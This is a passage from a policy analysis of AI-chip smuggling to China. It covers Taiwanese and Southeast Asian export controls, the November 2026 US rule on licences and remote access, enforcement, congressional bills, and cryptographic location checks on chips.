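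The economic objection is weak if Taiwan copies the American thresholds, because its companies already need an American licence to sell such chips to China and would lose little lawful trade. Retaliation is a more serious concern. Wu Chia-hsun, also of the Chung-Hua Institution, warned that Chinese rules introduced in April to counter foreign sanctions could expose Taiwanese engineers in cities such as Shanghai to prosecution or exit bans, according to a summary of Taipei Times reports. A company that refuses a Chinese order because of Taiwanese law might then face penalties in China.

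Taiwan's government has its own reasons for caution about tightening export controls. In 2025 it restricted chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the location of its representative office there, then withdrew the measure two days later. After the Shanghai rack came to light, Wu Cheng-wen, who heads Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council, said the government should discuss any further tightening with Washington, according to peoplenews.tw's *技嘉GB300捲流向中國疑雲 國科會：配合美國、遵守國際規範*.

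TSMC sent three people to the November hearing, and none spoke, UDN reports. Lawyers there supported controls in principle but worried about exporters whose customers had deceived them. Tseng Hao-wei of the law firm Dentons Taiwan argued that an exporter who did not know about a resale should not face the same liability as one who planned it. Another lawyer said that Taiwanese companies are generally too small to trace where their customers' customers send the chips. Several speakers thought the existing Act was enough and that the ministry could simply extend its list.

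Their concern about deceived exporters is fair, though Taiwanese criminal law normally requires intent unless a statute provides otherwise. The greater danger for an honest firm is an administrative penalty, such as an export suspension while officials examine one suspicious customer. The ministry said that many small companies have no internal system for checking exports.

### How other governments punish the same conduct

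Singapore, like Taiwan, brought charges over the lie told to the seller. Its charge of fraud by false representation carries up to 20 years in prison, so its courts can punish a false end-user statement far more severely than Taiwan's can. But a fraud charge, like breach of trust, requires that someone was deceived or betrayed, so it may not apply if the seller is part of the scheme.

Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act makes it a crime to export controlled goods without a licence, with a maximum of seven years in prison in ordinary cases. That is close to what Kung proposes, although prosecutors would still have to show that Japan controlled exports of the particular server to its destination. Malaysia's permit rule was enough for the airport seizures in Kuala Lumpur, but its government says it has no specific law against physical re-exports, so a permit requirement can evidently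 support a seizure without giving prosecutors an offence to charge.

### Would the list stop a server that leaves lawfully for Malaysia?

The new list would probably have caught some of the Keelung shipments. Sending 16 servers straight to the mainland would have been a crime, and customs officers would have had clear grounds to demand a permit for the 50 that went through Indonesia. The exporters might have obtained a permit by submitting more false papers, but they would have had to deceive another office. Those 66 servers held 528 chips.

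Gigabyte says it had all the permits it needed for the rack it sold to Malaysia, and the list would have required at most one more. For that permit, the *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023) of Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs require the exporter to supply the transaction documents and an assurance of end use, which the foreign buyer can write itself. Gigabyte's customer had already signed a similar promise and was not on the American Entity List, so the application would probably have succeeded.

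After that, the Malaysian company could have sent the rack to Shanghai without exporting anything from Taiwan. Article 27 punishes a later change of end user only if the goods were imported into Taiwan and ended up in military weapons. The regulations do let officials demand records of where exported goods finally went, and exporters must keep their documents for five years. A phone call in early 2026 might have prompted Gigabyte to look for the rack, but Gigabyte did not know the rack was in Shanghai until Bloomberg published the story.

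The regulations could make things easier for a buyer like Company-1. A permit normally lasts six months, but an exporter that has shipped controlled goods to the same importer at least five times in the previous six months can get a two-year permit for an unrestricted destination. A front company's frequent orders would help its supplier qualify. Exporters with an approved internal compliance programme can hold three-year permits covering several countries, buyers and end users, and don't have to submit proof of foreign re-export approval when they apply. Large server makers are the most likely to have such a programme.

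Ordinary applicants face one stricter condition. If they imported the goods and the original exporting country requires approval for a re-export, they must show that approval. This condition could have covered the many Company-1 servers that Super Micro assembled in the United States, but it had no effect then because the United States did not require a licence for that destination. The November 2026 rule requires one, and the ministry says the American customer that ordered the goods must apply for it, according to 聯合新聞網's *美國BIS對超級智慧晶片、伺服器遠端存取出口管制升級 經濟部說話了* (2026).

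Taiwanese customs could therefore become a second checkpoint for the American licence. But the condition in the Taiwanese regulations covers imported goods, which might not include a server assembled in Taiwan around Taiwanese-made chips. The ministry would have to extend the condition to locally made servers for the checkpoint to cover much of the trade.

The new American requirement does not cover shipments to Japan, and these would remain a gap in Taiwan's system too. Taiwan's regulations appear to waive the permit for controlled goods going there if the exporter has an approved compliance programme and the buyer is not on the entity list. A small trader like Flying Tiger would probably not qualify for the waiver, but a server maker selling to a Japanese front company might.

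## What are the US government and the sellers doing to stop it?

Taiwan's planned list would not cover a server that leaves the island lawfully and then changes hands in Malaysia. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tried to address that stage with an interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Such rules bind companies immediately, and the agency takes comments afterwards, in this case until 19 January 2027.

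BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) credits the text of the agency's own rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is odd for an agency to point out. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes the wording as a sign that officials disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all.

### Licences for five more countries

Sellers now need a licence to send chips such as the H100 or B300, or servers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to move them within those countries, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS reviews applications case by case and, according to the National Law Review, considers how well the country's own export controls work and how closely its officials cooperate with BIS. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*,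 the Commerce Department will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them. This gives Malaysia, which says it has no specific law against re-exporting chips, a reason to pass one.

The rule exempts recipients if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States. In return, the supplier must send BIS a monthly report listing the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity.

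This exemption relies on a company's American address, and several of the accused smugglers had one. Alan Hsu bought through a dormant Houston firm, and prosecutors say the Janford group used a Florida estate agency. If such a firm claimed to be opening a data centre in Malaysia, its supplier might only have to file a report with BIS the following month, by which time the servers could be gone. The report would still give investigators a name much sooner than they got Hsu's.

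Taiwan and Japan are not on the list, although the Keelung group allegedly sent servers through both. In those two places a seller needs a licence if it knows that the goods are for China, for a company with a Chinese parent, or for a data centre that serves Chinese firms above a set limit. The condition on Chinese parents is older than the new rule. BIS told companies in May 2026 that this condition had applied all along, even while the agency was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*, 2026).

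BIS may have left Taiwan off the list because a licence requirement there would have covered a large part of the world's AI server production. That reason does not apply to Japan. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman, so a sudden rise in shipments to Japan could lead the Secretary to add it.

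### The limit on computing power for Chinese firms

Another part of the rule applies in every foreign country. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million TPP. (The rule also covers companies from Macau and other places under a US arms embargo.) TPP adds up across chips, and an H100 has 15,832, so the limit is:

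12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

Rounding the H100 to 16,000 gives the usual figure of 750 chips, or about 94 eight-chip servers. The newer B300 counts for 56,000, so 215 of them reach the limit. A data centre would cross it with its 27th eight-chip B300 server, or with its third 72-chip rack of the kind listed in the Shanghai loan papers.

A tenant that stayed below the limit could not easily train a leading model. Will DePue estimated that training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips running for two to three months. With 200 to 300 of these chips, the same run would take one to three years. But the limit still allows enough chips for a satellite company that needs sixteen, or for a university laboratory.

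Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a Chinese customer across several sites. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the rule does not settle whether the shares of several Chinese customers at one site must be added together. If they need not be, a data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of ten Chinese firms without a licence.

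Sellers must now find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, the law presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This is a change from the Keelung case, where the sale allegedly went ahead despite the missing lease. The checks also cover those customers' own clients. If a Singaporean company rents chips to train a model for a firm in Beijing, the Beijing firm counts as having access to the chips.

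The rule also covers chips already installed. If a data centre in Johor bought its servers for local clients and later rents them to Chinese clients above the limit, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, and whoever holds the servers needs a licence. Sellers have to warn their buyers of this. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says data centres may need to amend their contracts, because existing ones may not give them the information the rule requires.

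Data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese firms must have a licence, not just a pending application, by 17 February 2027. The rule does not define "significant volume", but lawyers assume it means anything above the 12 million limit. An operator that misses the date will "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat only to a company that expects to buy more Nvidia chips.

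Under one exemption, a data centre may supply any amount of computing power for "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products or videos to show a user, if the seller reports the arrangement to BIS. The programs must do nothing else, and any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software is excluded. Social media companies and online shops could use the exemption for their feeds. An inspector would have trouble checking such a claim, since the same chips can also train a chatbot, and only the operator's own records would show that their use had changed.

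### The rule against the known routes

The table compares the new requirements with the routes that court cases and press investigations have described. Most of these cases are still untested allegations.

| Route | Example | Effect of the November rule |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan straight to mainland China | 16 Keelung servers | None, since US law already required a licence |
| Taiwan through Indonesia | 50 Keelung servers | A licence for the Indonesian leg as well |
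| Taiwan through Japan | 8 Keelung servers sent, 56 seized | No new licence for a buyer who seems Japanese |
| Large buyer in Southeast Asia | Company-1 | BIS can refuse the sale before the servers leave |
| Established Malaysian customer | Gigabyte rack | A licence, which BIS might well have granted |
| False end user inside the United States | Hsu's first order | None, since a domestic sale needs no licence |
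| Falsely described freight | "SANDKYAN" boxes, Kuala Lumpur seizures | None until someone opens the box |
| Renting abroad | Chinese developers in Malaysia | A licence above the limit |

The rule would help most against buyers like Company-1. For roughly two years, Super Micro's staff decided whether to trust Company-1, and colleagues allegedly worked to remove every hold. Under the new rule, Super Micro would have had to apply to BIS for licenses covering $2.5 billion in sales, and licensing officers don't earn bonuses from sales. An officer might still have accepted false leases, but BIS asked for shipments to stop in August 2025, so it would already have been suspicious of any application after that date.

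Flying Tiger's purchase would probably have gone through. Its order of 130 B300 servers came to about 58 million TPP, nearly five times the limit, but Flying Tiger claimed to be a Taiwanese company using the machines itself. The seller would have had to ask about the data centre's customers, but prosecutors say the man handling the project there was part of the plan.

The rule could also have a large effect on big rental contracts. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms rent about a million H100e abroad. If customers' shares are counted together, the firms would need more than 1,300 separate, unconnected data centres to keep all of it under the limit. Large tenants will have to obtain licences, stop renting or hide who they are.

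### Objections to the rule

The strongest legal criticism is that BIS may lack the power to regulate the renting of computing capacity. It used to advise that providing such capacity was outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale notes that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over cloud access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. The House has passed the bill, but it has not become law. BIS can reply that the new rule controls the movement and use of hardware, which existing law covers, and counts a change of use as a transfer. A court might accept that argument for new shipments but hesitate to apply it to servers that have not moved for two years.

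Lawyers also object to the rule's introduction, in which BIS now maintains that sellers always needed a licence if a Chinese company was the indirect purchaser or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS wants companies that sold without one to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims "significant but contestable". According to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, serving Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent from data centres in the region was not illegal before the rule. A company that relied on BIS's published advice would have a reasonable defence.

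The limit is low enough to affect ordinary businesses. WilmerHale points out that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence, as a small order. A higher limit would spare some data centres the paperwork but also allow larger training runs. At 25 million TPP, a tenant could rent more than 400 B300s.

Southeast Asian governments have mostly promised to comply while asking for easier terms. Singapore's ministries want "trusted access" for local companies, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. They have a fair complaint about the exemption for American firms. Suppliers can ship to the Singapore data centres of Amazon, Microsoft and Google without this licence and report the shipments to BIS the following month, while a Singaporean competitor must wait until its supplier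 has a licence. Washington's best answer is that American courts can reach American companies more easily. The cases against Hsu and others suggest that this helps more with punishing diversion than with preventing it.

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but would help US officials conduct checks there. He was less worried about transshipment, because most chips that sellers record as Singaporean sales never enter the country, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Singapore's home affairs ministry complains that the US Justice Department and the FBI gave its investigators little help despite repeated requests, particularly over Super Micro.

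Malaysia has the most to lose. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that six months of disruption at data centres and delays to a quarter of construction could lower economic growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That is the bank's worst case, and it is small for an economy that grew 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026. The government has told data centres not to serve the blacklisted companies. It has a strong reason to keep Washington's trust, because the industry has attracted nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

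Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Power use could be the more useful figure. The roughly 1,700 B200 servers that Company-1 could have bought for $510 million would have drawn about 24 megawatts when running, at 14 kilowatts each, while its alleged dummy servers would have drawn nothing. Honest buyers also leave servers in boxes for months, so a low reading proves little on its own, but one that stayed low for a year would be hard to explain.

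### Can BIS enforce it?

When Grunewald and Fist wrote in June 2025, BIS had a budget of $191 million, of which only about $55 million a year went to enforcement. The White House had requested $313 million for the 2026 fiscal year, a rise of 64%, and Grunewald and Fist urged Congress to grant it. They estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million from just three schemes reported in the press. Flying Tiger's alleged profit would add $21 million, which is more than a third of the enforcement budget. Comparing these profits with the budget is a better guide to the smugglers' incentive than to how much money BIS needs, but it does suggest that the agency is small for the task.

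The rule adds to the work of licensing officers, who must now handle applications for five countries, including the busiest data-centre markets in Southeast Asia, and decide on existing rental services within 90 days. Inspectors have to confirm what the applicants promise, but they depend on the host government for access and on what they can see during a visit. At Company-1 in December 2025, they allegedly saw a stock of replicas.

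BIS can punish large, established companies. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million for sending machines through South Korea to a Chinese company on the Entity List. That is twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows, and more than BIS's whole 2025 budget. The German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million in June 2026 over sales to Huawei. Such penalties frighten companies with shareholders and a reputation but mean little to a front company with no assets. They also come late, since Applied Materials made the shipments in 2021 and 2022.

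Paying informants may be a cheaper way to find smugglers than sending more inspectors. An anonymous tip started Singapore's fraud case, and someone told BIS about the chips in the New Jersey warehouse. Grunewald and Fist propose a reward scheme like the one run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties their tips lead to. It has paid them more than $2.2 billion since 2011, which implies at least $7 billion in penalties. A bipartisan Senate bill from April 2025 would set up a similar scheme for export controls. It might work less well there, because the rewards come out of fines and the offender has to be able to pay.

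### The two bills in Congress

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scandal over Jensen Huang and Megaspeed's former chief executive increased support in both parties for tighter controls. On 3 December, shortly before opening the hearing with Huang, Senator Tim Scott approved adding three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One, the Match Act, concerns chipmaking equipment, and the other two concern AI chips. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measures are likely to become law, but both chambers still have to vote and the president has to sign.

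As Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in 2025, the Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location verification on advanced chips before export, within about six months of the law's passage. Sellers would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was not at its declared location. This reporting duty could matter as much as the technology. Gigabyte acted on the Shanghai rack after a news report, and a legal duty would give sellers less room to wait for one.

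The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block some licensed exports to China. The House version, which the Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42 to 2 in January 2026, would require the Commerce Department to notify committees at least 30 days before approving certain exports, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). Congress could then pass a joint resolution to block the licence, but the president could veto it. Since he would normally support a licence that his own administration wanted to grant, Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him, so in practice the bill would mainly delay sales and publicise them.

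The bill to block H200 sales would not stop smugglers, because they do not apply for licences. Supporters such as Elizabeth Warren see lawful and unlawful sales as parts of the same problem, since both add to China's computing power. The argument against the bill is that it would raise the price of smuggled chips and so benefit the smugglers targeted by the other bill. Beijing has let so few licensed H200s into the mainland that blocking sales would currently have little effect on either China's computing power or the price of smuggled chips.

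### How software can check where a chip is

Checking a chip's location does not require a satellite receiver. The chip can hold a secret digital key, set in the factory, and use it to sign messages. A trusted computer at a known place, say Singapore, sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs and returns it. The signature identifies the chip, and the reply time puts an upper limit on its distance from the computer.

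Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance:

maximum distance ≈ 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip in Johor can reply to a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, takes at least 38 milliseconds. A reply within 15 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out all of mainland China. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. To cheat, a smuggler would have to extract the key from the chip and run it on a machine near Singapore, which is far harder than moving a sticker.

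This would have exposed Company-1's dummies, which could not have signed anything. It would work less well for servers declared as staying in Taiwan. The Chinese coast is less than 200 kilometres from the island, so moving a server there would change its response time by only about two milliseconds, and ordinary network delays can be larger than that.

The method has other limits. A server can't reply while it is in a box, so inspectors would have to decide how long a missing reply is acceptable. Some lawful owners, such as defence ministries and banks, keep their machines off the internet. Network congestion would cause false alarms, so a slow reply should lead to a second test or a visit before anyone cuts off a customer. A software update can also do little about chips already in China, because their owners have no reason to install it.

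Nvidia's main objection, which it made in 2025, is that hidden controls in a chip, such as a remote "kill switch", would give hackers a way in. That is a good argument against a kill switch, but a chip can sign a number on request without one. Buyers may still doubt that the function will stay so limited, and Beijing, already worried about hidden vulnerabilities in American chips, would have another reason to steer companies to Huawei. Privacy is a lesser problem if the test discloses only that a particular chip is within a certain distance, but a bigger one if the same software also reports what the chip is doing.

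Grunewald and Fist suggested that BIS could require location checks without a new law by making them a condition of export licences. When they wrote, this would not have covered sales to Malaysia or Thailand, which needed no licence until the November rule. BIS could now require a Malaysian buyer to prove every month that its chips were still in Malaysia, and refuse the next order if it did not. Taiwan and Japan would again be outside the system unless Congress made the checks universal.

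### What the sellers have changed

Nvidia has mostly responded by selling to fewer customers. It stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025, cut more than half of its Asian customers from its whitelist after the Keelung indictment, and has reportedly asked its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to four of the five countries in the new rule. Such a pause would be stricter than the rule, which allows licensed sales, but Nvidia could end it at any time.

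It is still unclear who at Nvidia is responsible for export compliance. The Korea Times reports that, according to lawmakers, Huang described the general counsel, Tim Teter, as responsible, but Teter told them he was not in charge of it. If both accounts are accurate, Nvidia had no agreed person to stop a doubtful sale.

Since late 2025, Nvidia has also worked on optional software that lets data-centre operators monitor their chips and could help show where the chips are. Smugglers would not install it voluntarily, so it would help mainly if Nvidia made it a condition of supply and treated refusal as a warning sign.

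Super Micro has dismissed some staff for breaking its policies, but the Keelung prosecutors' account suggests that bonuses for completed sales were also part of the problem. Gigabyte says it will look more closely at buyers' origins and shareholders. Neither step would let a manufacturer know that a rack had left the building. The settlement with Applied Materials went further in one respect, by requiring the company to audit its export compliance several times and certify the results to BIS every year.

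There is little evidence that the new safeguards work. The best evidence is the jump in the Chinese price of a B300 server by April 2026, which industry sources attributed to the crackdown on smuggling. But the price rose before most of the sellers' changes, and growing demand also pushed it up. Malaysian customs officers were still seizing servers in October, so smuggling continued after the arrests in Taiwan and the United States, though the smugglers may have bought those servers before the arrests.

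A better measure would be how many delivered servers a seller could locate a year later. Nvidia once tried a similar check at Megaspeed and counted about 86,000 of at least 136,000 chips. The sellers have little commercial reason to publish such counts for their other customers. The new rule's monthly reports will not supply them either, because they record what suppliers shipped, not where the hardware is now.
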